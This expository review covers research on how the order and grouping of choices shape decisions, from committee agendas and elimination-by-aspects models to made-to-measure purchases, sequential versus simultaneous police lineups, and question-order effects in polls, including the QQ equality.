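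Protecting a committee against its chair may make it more attractive to lobbyists. Anesi and Yu consider a committee that chooses a policy in each period and then revises its opinion of the policy it has just tried. Suppose that without lobbying it would choose B, then A, then A again. If a lobby that favours A forces A through in the first period, this could backfire. The committee would start the second period with experience of A instead of B, might turn to C, and could end up choosing A once in three periods instead of twice.

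But suppose that there is a Condorcet winner whatever the committee has learned, so the agenda never matters. B was the Condorcet winner at the start and still beats every other untried policy, so in the second period the committee must choose A or B. If it chooses B, it enters the third period with the experience it would have had without the lobby, and it chooses A. Either way, the lobby can't lose by intervening. Anesi and Yu proved this for a broad class of committees. Their theorem shows that a lobby would have a motive to intervene, though it would still need the means to do so.

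### Path independence

The economist Charles Plott, who later ran committee experiments on agendas with Michael Levine, studied a general test of whether dividing up a choice makes a difference. The condition appears in Plott (1973), *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*. Let *c* be a rule that takes any set of options and returns the one or ones it selects. The rule is *path independent* if, for any two sets *S* and *T*,

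*c*(*S* ∪ *T*) = *c*(*c*(*S*) ∪ *c*(*T*)).

On the left, the chooser selects from all the options at once, while on the right she selects from each set separately and then from the winners. The condition rules out split effects as well as path dependence, because dividing the options in any way must give the same result as not dividing them.

Someone who always picks the highest option in a fixed ranking meets the condition, since the best option overall is also the best in its own group. Majority voting in the three-voter cycle can't meet it, because the three agendas produce three different winners and at most one of them can match what the voters would choose from the full set.

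A single person with a definite rule can also fail the test. Suppose a diner always orders the second-cheapest wine. Given bottles at £10, £15, £20 and £30, she orders the £15 one. If the waiter instead offers the two cheaper bottles first and then the other two, she picks the £15 and £30 bottles, and then the £30 bottle from that pair.

A rule that always selects exactly one option is path independent only if it follows a fixed ranking. Path independence requires that the option chosen from a set also be chosen from every smaller set containing that option. Choices between pairs therefore cannot form a cycle, so they must follow a ranking.

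### Elimination by aspects

People don't always make the same choice from the same options, so psychologists often predict the probability of each choice. In the *constant ratio model*, each option has a value, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total value. If three options have equal value, each has a 1/3 chance of being chosen.

If two of the options are compared first and the winner is then compared with the third, each of the first two must win two comparisons. Its chance of winning each is 1/2, so its chance of being chosen is 1/4. The third option needs to win only once, so its chance is 1/2. Being compared last has raised its chance from 1/3 to 1/2, even though nobody's values have changed.

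Hauser (1986) explains in *Agendas and Consumer Choice* that the constant ratio model also has trouble with similar options. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to choose a Honda Accord or a Buick Skyhawk, and the dealer adds a second Accord that differs only trivially from the first. The model gives each car a 1/3 chance, so the predicted chance of buying an Accord rises from 50% to 67%.

Amos Tversky's *elimination by aspects*, from 1972, avoids this. Each option is a bundle of aspects, such as "Honda" or "costs under $10,000", and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left. The probability of choosing option *x* from a set *T* is

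P(*x* | *T*) = Σ [*u*(*a*) / *U*] × P(*x* | *Tₐ*).

Here *u*(*a*) is the weight of aspect *a*, and *Tₐ* is the set of options in *T* that have it. *U* is the total weight of the aspects that some but not all options in *T* have, and the sum covers the ones that *x* has. Aspects common to every option are excluded because they eliminate nothing.

In this example, the Buick has a weight of 10, the aspects that the two Accords share have a weight of 9, and each Accord's own trim has a weight of 1. When the choice is between the Buick and one Accord, each car has a total weight of 10 and a 50% chance of being chosen. With all three cars on offer, the total weight is 21. The Buick's chance is then 10/21, or 48%, and each Accord's chance is (9/21 × 1/2) + 1/21, or 26%. Most of the second Accord's share comes from the first Accord.

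The full model can need up to 2ⁿ − 2 weights for *n* options. In 1979 Tversky and Shmuel Sattath proposed a simpler version, the *preference tree*, in which aspects divide the options into branches that don't overlap. An example in Kohli and Jedidi (2017), *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, divides travel into ground and air, then ground travel into train, bus and car, and air travel into three classes of ticket. With ten options, a tree needs at most 18 weights instead of 1,022.

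Tversky and Sattath proved that on such a tree, elimination by aspects gives the same probabilities as choosing one branch at a time in proportion to each branch's total weight. In the car example, the Honda branch has a weight of 11 and the Buick branch 10. A buyer who chooses the brand first and then the car picks each Accord with probability 11/21 × 1/2, or 26% again. So we can't tell from her choices alone whether she worked down the tree or picked aspects at random. Kohli and Jedidi proved that preference trees are also equivalent to the nested logit model, a standard statistical model of choice.

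### Top-down and bottom-up agendas

Hauser used these models to work out when an imposed order changes a person's choice. In a *top-down agenda*, the chooser picks a group of options and then one option from it, as when a university department decides on a subfield before looking at the candidates. In a *bottom-up agenda*, she picks the best option in each group and then compares the winners, as when the department interviews everyone and then compares the best candidates from each subfield.

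| How the person chooses | Can a top-down agenda change the probabilities? | Can a bottom-up agenda? |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to value (constant ratio) | No | Yes |
| Elimination by aspects | Yes, unless the aspects form a tree or a complete grid and the agenda follows it | Yes |
| Branch by branch, by total weight | Yes, unless the agenda fits the chooser's own branches | Yes |

The constant ratio model is the only probabilistic rule whose results no top-down agenda can alter. If two of three equally valued options are grouped together, the pair has a 2/3 chance of being chosen and each member has half of that, or 1/3, the same as without grouping. This result assumes that a group's chance is the sum of its members' chances. If someone instead gave each group an equal chance, whatever its size, the paired options would each have a 1/4 chance and the third option would have 1/2. Hauser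 knew of no probabilistic rule that was immune to bottom-up agendas. A person who always follows a fixed ranking is immune to both kinds of agenda, because her choices are path independent.

The exception for grids applies to many ordinary markets. Suppose televisions come as consoles or portables, in colour or black and white, and a buyer who uses elimination by aspects gives these weights: colour 0.499, black and white 0.001, console 0.251, portable 0.249. She chooses the black-and-white portable about once in a thousand times. Asking her to decide first between console and portable, or first between colour and black and white, does not change her probability of choosing any of the four types.

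But suppose she must first choose between two mixed pairs, one of which contains the colour console and the black-and-white portable. Her chance of choosing the black-and-white portable rises to 12.5%, because she picks that pair about half the time, and within it only the worse set has the feature "portable", which carries nearly a quarter of the total weight. In the free choice, selecting on "portable" would have left the colour portable as a rival, and it would almost always have won. Hauser concluded that the seller of an inferior product gains if buyers compare it with the best product, which differs from it in every respect.

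Bottom-up agendas can help a buyer choose well if she makes the easy comparisons first. With the weights changed to 0.4 for colour, 0.1 for black and white, 0.3 for console and 0.2 for portable, the colour console has a 48% chance of being picked in a free choice. That chance rises to just under 50% if the buyer first compares televisions that differ only in colour, where her preference is strong. It falls to 46% if she first compares consoles with portables of the same colour type.

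Agendas can even lead someone to choose an option that is worse than another in one way and better in none. In another of Hauser's examples, a traveller chooses a tour company in January and a trip in June. Both companies offer Japan on the same airline, but only the first includes free drinks. The second also offers Hong Kong. If the traveller compares the companies only by what is unique to each, Hong Kong outweighs the drinks, so she chooses the second company and then most likely goes to Japan without the drinks. With Hauser's weights, the probability of this outcome is 93%, but it would be zero if she chose from all the trips at once. Hauser considers this reasonable, because she may value being able to postpone deciding where to go.

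These results are about models. Hauser suggested that people work from the top down when they know little about the options or when it is hard to find out more, and from the bottom up when they know the options well. He left this suggestion for others to test.

### Fixed criteria in a fixed order

A person's choices can form a cycle without any randomness. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) models a person who eliminates options by one criterion after another, always in the same order. At each step, the person removes every option that another remaining option beats on that criterion.

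Suppose a shopper is considering three laptops. A is the best and costs £900, B is the next best and costs £820, and C is the worst and costs £750. She first rules out any laptop that costs over £100 more than another on offer, and then takes the best of those left. Offered two at a time, she chooses A over B and B over C, because the price differences are under £100. But she chooses C over A, because A costs £150 more. As Manzini and Mariotti point out, no utility function can represent such choices, because for every option there is another that she would choose over it.

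Each of the shopper's criteria is sensible by itself, since the price rule is consistent and the quality rule is an ordinary ranking. Au and Kawai (2011), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice with Transitive Rationales*, showed more generally that criteria this consistent can still produce cycles.

Given all three laptops at once, the shopper always chooses B, because C rules out A on price and B is better than C. If she put quality first, she would always choose A. If a salesman instead showed her two laptops and then had her compare the winner with the third, he could sell her any of them by showing it last, as the chair could with the three voters.

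In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, Manzini and Mariotti (2011) give an example with three criteria in which any of three options can win from the full set, depending on the order of the criteria. They also proved that every pattern of choices between pairs fits some list of criteria, so only choices from larger sets can show that the model is wrong. Under any fixed list, an option that wins every pairwise comparison must also win from the full set, because each rival is eliminated by the first criterion that separates it from the winner, if not sooner. A shopper who chose A over B and A over C, but B from all three, could not be applying fixed criteria in a fixed order.

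## Experiments in which people choose step by step

The models of elimination predict that changing the sequence can change which option people choose, but they rely on assumptions about how people vote and shop. Researchers have tested the prediction by giving people the same options in different sequences. Some experiments involved committees and others involved real purchases. A few had a right answer, so the researchers could also tell which sequence led to better choices.

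### Committees and their chairs

One of the earliest tests began in a large flying club to which Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged. They recount in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that the club had to decide, by majority vote at a single meeting, how many aircraft to keep and of what kinds. Earlier discussions had reduced the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda. They designed a series of votes to lead to the kind of fleet they wanted, and the club chose it.

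A club choosing among several hundred fleets in one evening has too little time to compare them two at a time, but it can vote on one feature at a time, such as the number of planes, and discard every fleet that lacks the winning feature. Members then choose between groups of fleets, which makes it less obvious how to vote. For example, a member who ranks fleet A first, C second and B third may have to vote either to keep A and B or to keep only C. She votes for A and B if she wants the group that contains her favourite, and for C if she wants to avoid the worst fleet. If she compares the average value of each group, her vote depends on how much she prefers A to C. Plott and Levine's model allows for all three. Someone who roughly knows the members' preferences can use the model to design an agenda, while members who don't know one another's preferences can't easily see where each vote will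 lead.

The club made the decision only once, so its meeting can't show what it would have chosen under a different agenda. Plott and Levine therefore turned to laboratory committees. They paid each member an amount that depended on which option the committee chose, which let them set the members' preferences and then change the agenda. They concluded that it seems possible, within a range of circumstances, to control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda, but they did not know how wide that range was.

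Voters' experience limits how much a chair can influence the outcome through the agenda. Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt reported in 1989 that members of laboratory committees voted sincerely in their first meetings, even when they knew one another's preferences. Strategic voting appeared only after several meetings with the same preferences and agenda. A chair who relies on sincere voting is therefore safer with a decision that the group makes only once, such as the flying club's.

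A chair should have less power when the proposals are unrelated and the committee can pass any number of them. Fischbacher and Schudy tested this in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (2020), with committees of three voting on three proposals. Each proposal gave 6 points to a different member and took 2 points from each of the other two. If all three passed, every member would gain 2 points, but each proposal alone would leave two of the three members worse off.

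Selfish members who look ahead would reject every proposal, whatever the order. The third and last proposal would fail because nobody could repay its supporters. Knowing this, nobody would support the second in the hope of help with the third, and the first would fail for the same reason.

The 225 participants, most of them students at the University of Konstanz, often behaved differently. Each voted in 12 rounds, and the committees changed every round so that nobody could build a reputation. In some sessions the computer ordered the proposals at random, and in others a chair chose the order. Members often supported early proposals that lowered their own scores, hoping that the beneficiary would return the favour, and many beneficiaries did. Chairs who put their own proposals first gained from this, especially when everyone could see how each member had voted.

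Members whose proposals the chair put last were less willing to support the chair's proposal, mainly when the ballot was secret. This did not deter chairs from favouring themselves. But chairs returned favours more often than other members did, and committees with a chair passed more proposals than committees with a random order. Since every proposal that passed added 2 points to the committee's total, the members gained on average.

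These proposals had no logical connection, so List's theorem cannot explain why their order mattered. One vote affected the next because members rewarded those who had helped them. Fischbacher and Schudy did not let members talk or make binding agreements, either of which might change the chair's advantage in a real committee.

In Casella's *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control* (2008), the chair's control over the order of proposals had very little effect on the group's total payoff in every version of the model that Casella calculated. Each member had one ordinary vote on every proposal and a single bonus vote to use on any one of them. A chair could try delaying a favourite proposal until the others had used up their bonus votes, but the order can also reveal which proposal the chair cares about most. Other members may then save their bonus votes for proposals where they won't have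 to compete with the chair's, which can help the chair.

In the laboratory, most people used the bonus vote on the proposal they cared about most. If everyone does this and nobody knows the others' preferences, a member can expect to face the same number of bonus votes on every proposal and has no reason to use hers earlier or later. This rule works the same way in any order, so the chair can't exploit it by choosing the order. Payoffs were almost the same as they would have been if nobody had controlled the order. In Fischbacher and Schudy's committees, by contrast, everyone knew who would benefit from each proposal, so members could exchange favours.

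### Buyers who decide one thing at a time

An imposed sequence of choices can change a person's final choice even when she is deciding alone. The preference-tree model predicts no change if she first chooses between groups of options and those groups match the way she already sorts them. Kahn, Moore and Glazer (1987) restricted people's choices in a similar way in *Experiments in Constrained Choice*, and their results contradicted such models. In *The Influence of External Constraints on Brand Choice*, Glazer, Kahn and Moore (1991) attributed the discrepancy to a bias against options that stand alone.

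In the earlier example of two Honda Accords and a Buick, the model gives the Buick a 48% chance whether or not the buyer picks a brand first. A bias against lone options would lower that chance when she has to pick a brand first, because choosing Buick leaves her nothing more to choose. This bias isn't necessarily a mistake, since she may want to put off part of the decision, like Hauser's traveller.

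Such experiments leave open whether an imposed order also matters when people spend their own money. Levav, Heitmann and colleagues ran three field experiments, reported in *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2010), in which customers configured made-to-measure suits or cars. A car buyer makes decisions such as the engine, interior colour and wheel rims, some of which offer many more options than others. The researchers started some customers with the decisions that had the most options and others with those that had the fewest. Everyone had the same options and could go back and change any decision.

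The order affected the design of both the suits and the cars, and also the price of the cars. *The New York Times* later reported that the average difference was more than €1,500 per car. The customers differed in how often they accepted the default, the option the seller had preselected. A seller who puts the longest lists first and makes expensive options the default can therefore increase its revenue without removing any options.

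In a 2008 summary of the project, the researchers attributed this to mental fatigue. They argued that people put too much effort into the first few decisions, as if no others would follow. If those decisions involve long lists, people have little energy left and accept defaults later, even when there are only a few options to compare. People who start with the short lists have more energy when they reach the long ones.

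The evidence that order matters is stronger than the evidence that fatigue explains why. The fatigue explanation draws on research that treats self-control as a resource that runs down with use. In 2016 a group of 23 laboratories tried to reproduce this depletion with about 2,000 participants and found almost no effect. People may accept later defaults for other reasons, such as boredom or a habit formed during the first few decisions.

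*How does the order of choices affect consumer decisions?* (Levav, Reinholtz and Lin, 2012) reports some support for habit. Participants considered the choices of a business traveller who needed a flight, a hotel and a rental car. They looked at more options when the lists grew longer from one choice to the next than when the lists grew shorter. A person who begins with a short list can easily look at everything on it, and may keep searching thoroughly as the lists get longer. Fatigue could also explain the result.

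What a person has already bought can also influence what she buys next. Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues, in *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* (2020), distinguish three ways in which this happens:

- *Preference updating*: someone who picks an expensive option concludes that she cares about quality and picks another expensive option next time.
- *Background contrast*: someone who has just seen a four-star hotel cost far more than a three-star one finds a moderate difference small in the next city, and so becomes more willing to pay it.
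- *Balancing*: someone who has spent a lot on one item economises on the next to stay within her budget.

The first effect makes successive choices more alike and the other two make them less alike, so an experiment that measures only the total effect of order may find little even if all three are strong. Donkers and colleagues predicted that accepting a default would weaken the first two, because a person who hasn't thought much about a choice learns little from it. They expected balancing to persist, because the person has spent the money either way. Three experiments and a field study with a carmaker supported the prediction that defaults weaken the influence of one choice on the next. An expensive default can therefore backfire on the seller, because although more buyers accept it, those who do are less likely to conclude that they like expensive things and to keep choosing them.

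None of these field experiments shows which order is better for the buyer, because the only evidence of people's tastes is what they chose.

### Sixteen options in five rounds

Besedes, Deck and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices*, gave people choices with a best answer. Each of 16 options was a list of card numbers. After choosing an option, a participant drew one card from a shuffled on-screen deck of 100 and won $25 if its number was on that option's list. Participants could see how many of each card the deck contained, so they could add up each option's chance of winning. The chance was about 80% for the best option and 34% for the worst.

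The 111 participants (average age 48) each made the choice in three ways, in random order. The researchers changed the deck slightly and shuffled the options each time.

- *All at once*: they chose from all 16 options.
- *Elimination*: they chose one of four options, then compared it with three new ones, and so on for five rounds.
- *Tournament*: they chose one option from each of four groups of four, then chose among the four winners.

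| | All at once | Elimination | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best option | 23% | 25% | 36% |
| Average loss in the chance of winning, in percentage points | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Average time in seconds | 89 | 124 | 142 |

People chose the best option significantly more often with the tournament than with either of the other methods. Elimination also used five rounds of four options but was hardly better than choosing all at once, so splitting the choice was not enough by itself. The gain in money was small, at two percentage points of a $25 prize, or 50 cents.

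Part of the difference in results between the two sequences comes from how many rounds the best option must win. In each round, people picked the best of the four options a little under half the time. In a tournament, the best of the 16 must win twice. Under elimination, it must win five times if it appears in the first round, but only once if it appears in the last. If errors were independent, the best option would win 16% of the time under elimination and 23% in a tournament. People did better than that with both methods, so either their errors were not independent or some options were easier to recognise as best than others.

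Another disadvantage of elimination was that people favoured the option they had already chosen. Besedes and colleagues estimated that being picked in the previous round increased an option's appeal as much as adding 10 percentage points to its chance of winning. For example, a previously chosen option with a 70% chance was about as attractive as a new one with an 80% chance. An early mistake was therefore likely to last. In the final round of a tournament, all four options have already won once, so none has this advantage.

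People did not recognise which method helped them. More than half liked choosing all at once best, and half ranked the tournament last. Of the 30 people who did best in the tournament, 73% preferred choosing all at once and 17% preferred the tournament. When participants made a fourth choice, usually by the method they liked best, 15% of those who chose all at once found the best option, compared with 40% of those who used the tournament. Because people had partly selected their own method, this gap doesn't measure the effect of the method alone.

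The tournament may also have helped because people spent longer on it, although they spent nearly as long on elimination and got little benefit. A more serious limitation is that these options differed only in their chance of paying out. A person choosing a health plan or a flat has to decide how much each feature matters, and may decide differently after seeing different groups of options.

### Police lineups

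In a police lineup, the police show a witness one suspect and several *fillers*, people they know to be innocent. In a *simultaneous* lineup, the witness sees all the faces together and may pick one or none. A *sequential* lineup replaces that single choice with a series of yes/no questions, in which she sees one face at a time and answers before seeing the next.

The argument for showing a witness the faces in a lineup one at a time is that she has to compare each face with her memory. If she sees them all together, she may pick the one that looks most like the culprit, even if the culprit isn't there. Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells tested this in 1985 with students who had witnessed a staged theft. When the thief was in the lineup, 58% identified him from a simultaneous lineup and 50% from a sequential one. When an innocent suspect replaced him, 43% picked that person from a simultaneous lineup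 and 17% from a sequential one.

Many later experiments found an effect in the same direction. In 2011, Nancy Steblay, Jennifer Dysart and Wells combined 72 comparisons involving about 13,000 witnesses. In the studies that tested lineups both with and without the culprit, the sequential procedure reduced correct identifications by 8 percentage points and mistaken choices from lineups without the culprit by 22 points.

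Laboratory witnesses know that nobody will go to prison because of their answer, so researchers also tried the procedures in real investigations. In a trial in three Illinois cities, reported in 2006, witnesses picked the suspect in 60% of simultaneous lineups and a filler in 3%, compared with 45% and 9% in sequential lineups. But the officer in charge knew who the suspect was only in the simultaneous lineups, and could have steered those witnesses, even unintentionally. The trial therefore can't show whether simultaneous lineups had better results because witnesses saw everyone at once or because the officer knew who the suspect was.

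The main field trial, which Wells, Steblay and Dysart published in 2015, removed this problem. In four American police jurisdictions, they randomly assigned 494 people who had witnessed real crimes to either a simultaneous or a sequential lineup. Laptops displayed the photographs, and the officers present did not know which photograph showed the suspect. Witnesses identified the suspect about 25% of the time, with no significant difference between the procedures. They picked a filler from 18% of simultaneous lineups and 11% of sequential ones.

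Picking a filler is certainly a mistake, so the sequential procedure prevented some errors. But the researchers didn't know which suspects were guilty, so equal rates of suspect identification could include different proportions of correct and mistaken identifications. Karen Amendola and John Wixted tried to address this by examining the other evidence in cases from Austin, one of the sites. They found stronger evidence against suspects whom witnesses had identified from simultaneous lineups, which suggests that those identifications were more often right. Steblay, Dysart and Wells replied that the Austin cases were not a representative sample of the trial.

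The central dispute is whether a sequential lineup makes witnesses better at telling guilty people from innocent ones or only less willing to pick anyone. Greater caution can look like greater accuracy. In a simple model, every face feels familiar to the witness to some degree. This familiarity varies by chance, but on average it is one standard deviation stronger for the culprit than for an innocent suspect. The witness says yes if the feeling is strong enough.

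| Feeling required for a yes | Identifies the culprit | Identifies an innocent suspect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two averages | 69% | 31% | 2.2 |
| One standard deviation higher | 31% | 7% | 4.6 |

The witness's memory is equally good in both rows, but the ratio of correct to mistaken identifications, which early studies often used to measure accuracy, more than doubles.

Caution alone doesn't easily explain Lindsay and Wells's result. In this simple model, witnesses who became just cautious enough for correct identifications to fall from 58% to 50% would still pick the innocent suspect about 35% of the time, rather than the 17% observed. But Curt Carlson, Scott Gronlund and Steven Clark showed in 2008 that the advantage Lindsay and Wells found depended on who else was in the lineup and where in the sequence the suspect appeared.

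In 2012, Laura Mickes, Heather Flowe and Wixted used witnesses' statements of confidence to separate caution from discrimination. They calculated the rates of correct and mistaken identification several times, first counting only the most confident identifications and then including less confident ones. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve for each procedure. A change in caution moves a witness along the curve, while better discrimination raises the whole curve. The curve for simultaneous lineups was, if anything, higher, possibly because seeing the faces together helps a witness ignore features they all share, such as a beard the police required of every filler, and focus on those that distinguish the culprit.

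Wells and others objected that the curves leave out most cases in which a witness picks a filler. A lineup protects an innocent suspect partly by giving a mistaken witness someone else to pick, so a higher curve may reflect whom mistaken witnesses pick as well as how well witnesses remember. In 2014 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the question of which procedure is better remained unresolved.

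Even if everyone agrees that mistaken identifications are worse than missed ones, what police should do depends on why showing lineup faces one at a time reduces mistaken identifications. If it only makes witnesses more cautious, police could prevent as many mistaken identifications by showing all the faces together and disregarding hesitant answers. If it helps witnesses tell the culprit from innocent people, that substitute would lose more correct identifications for the same reduction in mistaken ones.

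## Experiments on judgments, estimates and survey answers

A witness at a lineup picks a face or nobody, but many other judgments end in an opinion or a number, such as whether a politician is honest, what a house is worth or how likely a car is to break down. Reordering or dividing the questions can shift an estimate by a little or a lot. If the true figure is on record, researchers can check whether the estimate moved towards it.

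### Clinton, Gore and the order of two questions

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) uses this poll as its main example. Clinton was rated honest by 50% of respondents who were asked about him first and 57% of those asked about him second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when comparing answers to the first question, but only three when comparing answers to the second.

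Gallup split its sample at random, so the two halves should have started with similar opinions. The usual explanation for why Clinton's and Gore's ratings converged is that people who have just judged one man use him as a standard for the other, and the two men seemed alike. But related questions don't always have this effect. The table shows four Gallup polls, excluding people who gave no opinion.

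| Share answering yes | When the question came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton is honest | 53% | 59% |
| Gore is honest | 76% | 67% |
| Newt Gingrich is honest | 48% | 41% |
| Bob Dole is honest | 69% | 71% |
| Many or almost all white people dislike black people | 42% | 54% |
| Many or almost all black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% |
| Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 66% | 54% |
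| Joe Jackson should be eligible | 48% | 36% |

The ratings of Gingrich and Dole, two Republican leaders, moved apart. Both answers about racial hostility went up, and both answers about the banned baseball players went down. A pollster who knows only that two questions are related can't predict which of these shifts will occur.

The order of questions sometimes makes no difference. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, in both orders, and found that the order did not affect the answers. By contrast, *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes an American poll from December 2008 in which 78% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going, compared with 88% of those who had just been asked about George W. Bush's performance as president.

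Opinions also change for reasons unrelated to question order. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) notes that in a Gallup poll taken a month after the Clinton–Gore one, 56% called Clinton honest and only 47% called Gore honest. Comparing one order in September with the other in October would therefore not isolate the effect of order. Jenke and King, in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, report that about 25% of respondents change their answer when they get the same yes/no question again later, even if nothing relevant has happened. Random assignment averages out this instability across the two halves of a poll, but no one can tell whether the order changed a particular respondent's answer.

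People are more tired when they reach later questions, and the effect of tiredness could be mistaken for the influence of an earlier answer. *Administration-order effects in head-to-head comparisons of the EQ-5D-3L and EQ-5D-5L descriptive systems*, a 2026 British study of two versions of a health questionnaire, separates these effects. Some people completed one version early and the other late, while others completed only the late one. Since the late questions were identical and in the same position, any difference between these groups comes from having answered the earlier version.

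### The QQ equality

The Clinton–Gore answers contain a regularity that the separate percentages hide.

| | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes to Clinton only | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Yes to Gore only | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |

Putting Gore first raised the share saying yes to both by about seven points and lowered the share saying no to both by almost the same amount. The share who gave the two men different answers stayed at about 22%, and the exact difference between the orders was only 0.3 points. The *QQ equality* (for "quantum question") is the hypothesis that this always holds: the chance that the two answers disagree is the same in both orders. In symbols, with each answer written in the order in which people gave it,

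P(A yes, B no) + P(A no, B yes) = P(B yes, A no) + P(B no, A yes).

Wang and Busemeyer derived it from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, without assuming that quantum physics plays any part in the brain. The model represents a person's belief as an arrow of length one. In the simplest version, each possible answer is a direction, with yes at right angles to no. The chance of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's shadow, or *projection*, on that answer's direction. After the person answers, the arrow points in the direction of her answer, and the chances for the next question depend on that new direction.

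In their illustration, someone has a 70% chance of saying yes to Clinton if asked about him first, and a 96% chance of saying yes to Gore if asked about him first. The two yes directions are 45 degrees apart, so after any answer to one question, the arrow lies 45 degrees from both answers to the other. Whichever man comes second therefore has a 50% chance of getting a yes. The gap between their ratings disappears in second place, a more extreme version of what Gallup found.

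The equality follows from one line of algebra. Let *A* and *B* be the operations that project a belief onto yes for each question, and let *I* be the operation that leaves it unchanged. The chance of yes to A and then no to B is the expected value of *A*(*I* − *B*)*A*, given the person's initial belief. The chance of no to A and then yes to B is the expected value of (*I* − *A*)*B*(*I* − *A*). Because projecting twice is the same as projecting once, the two expressions add up to *A* + *B* − *AB* − *BA*, which stays the same when *A* and *B* are swapped. The model has no parameter that could be adjusted afterwards to make this prediction fit the data.

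In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 72 datasets. According to Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014), these were four Gallup polls, 66 Pew Research Center surveys and two laboratory experiments. Each national survey had between 651 and 3,006 participants. The equality held closely when the two questions were asked back to back, but not in a survey that asked a third question between them.

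It also failed in the poll about Rose and Jackson, where 34% of respondents answered the two questions differently in one order and 19% in the other. Interviewers introduced each question by reminding respondents why the player was ineligible. Rose had faced charges of gambling on baseball, and Jackson of taking gamblers' money to fix the 1919 World Series. The derivation assumes that only the first answer changes a person's state of mind before the second question, but these respondents had also heard a new accusation.

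The quantum model is not the only one that predicts the equality. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a much simpler habit will do. Suppose a person repeats her first answer with probability *r*, and otherwise answers the second question as if it stood alone. If she would say yes to the two questions with probabilities *p* and *q* when each comes first, her answers disagree with probability

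(1 − *r*) × [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)],

which doesn't depend on the order. With 50% for Clinton, 68% for Gore and a one-in-four chance of repetition, Clinton rises to 54.5% in second place, Gore falls to 63.5%, and the answers disagree 37.5% of the time in both orders.

This habit can't explain all the polls, because it always pulls the second rating towards the first. Gingrich's rating should have risen when he followed the more popular Dole, but it fell. Kang notes that Wang and colleagues had tested a repetition model of this kind, which predicted order effects proportional to the difference between the two ratings. Across the human data, the correlation between the order effects and that difference was only 0.04.

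More flexible models do better. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* presents a class of repetition models that make the equality certain or very likely and fit the 72 datasets about as well as the quantum model. In *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, Costello and Watts also derive the equality without quantum theory, using ordinary probability with random errors and a tendency for the first question to bring certain memories to mind.

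The simplest quantum model makes further predictions that fail. It represents each answer as a single direction, which implies that the chance of a yes to Gore after a yes to Clinton equals the chance of a yes to Clinton after a yes to Gore. In the Gallup data, the first is 92% and the second is 74%. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) derived a set of such equations and found that the simplest models failed these tests in most cases. A quantum account therefore has to represent answers with several dimensions, which makes it harder to refute.

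A pair of questions can satisfy the equality and still have a large order effect, and nobody can infer from the equality how people arrived at their answers. A pollster who finds that it holds can trust the share of people who give different answers for Clinton and Gore more than either man's rating. If it fails, she should check whether something besides the first answer differed between the orders, or whether some people repeat a yes more readily than a no.

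### Stating a belief after each piece of evidence

Asking for interim answers can create an order effect by itself. In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn reviewed experiments in which people saw several pieces of evidence and stated how strongly they believed something. Some judged once at the end, and others after every item. Those who judged after every item mostly gave too much weight to the latest one. When the series was short and simple, those who judged only at the end tended to give too much weight to the first item.

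Hogarth and Einhorn explained the step-by-step result with a rule in which favourable evidence moves a belief part of the way to certainty and unfavourable evidence moves it part of the way to zero. Suppose someone starts at 50% and each item moves her halfway. Good news followed by bad takes her to 75% and then 37.5%, while bad news followed by good takes her to 25% and then 62.5%. Someone who followed probability theory and regarded the two items as equally strong would return to 50% in either order. An employer who asks interviewers for a running verdict on a candidate may therefore be choosing a bias towards the end of the interview over one towards its start.

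### Narrowing down an amount

Interviewers who ask about money often get no answer. In AHEAD, a large survey of older Americans, 98% of people said whether they owned shares, but only 54% of the owners would or could say what the shares were worth. Interviewers asked the rest a series of yes/no questions, called *unfolding brackets*, to narrow the range. In the Health and Retirement Study, a companion survey, interviewers began with "Would it amount to $25,000 or more?" and went up to $100,000 after a yes or down to a smaller amount after a no.

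Hurd (1997), in *Anchoring Effects in the HRS*, reports that the bracket a household's holdings fall into typically accounts for about 80% of the variation in the logarithm of those holdings, compared with about 20% for the household's other recorded characteristics.

Earlier answers determine which questions come later, but that alone does not distort the results here. A woman who knows that her shares are worth $60,000 will end up in the bracket between $25,000 and $100,000 whatever amount the interviewer asks about first. If the starting amount changes the results, it must have changed people's answers. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number that someone has just considered.

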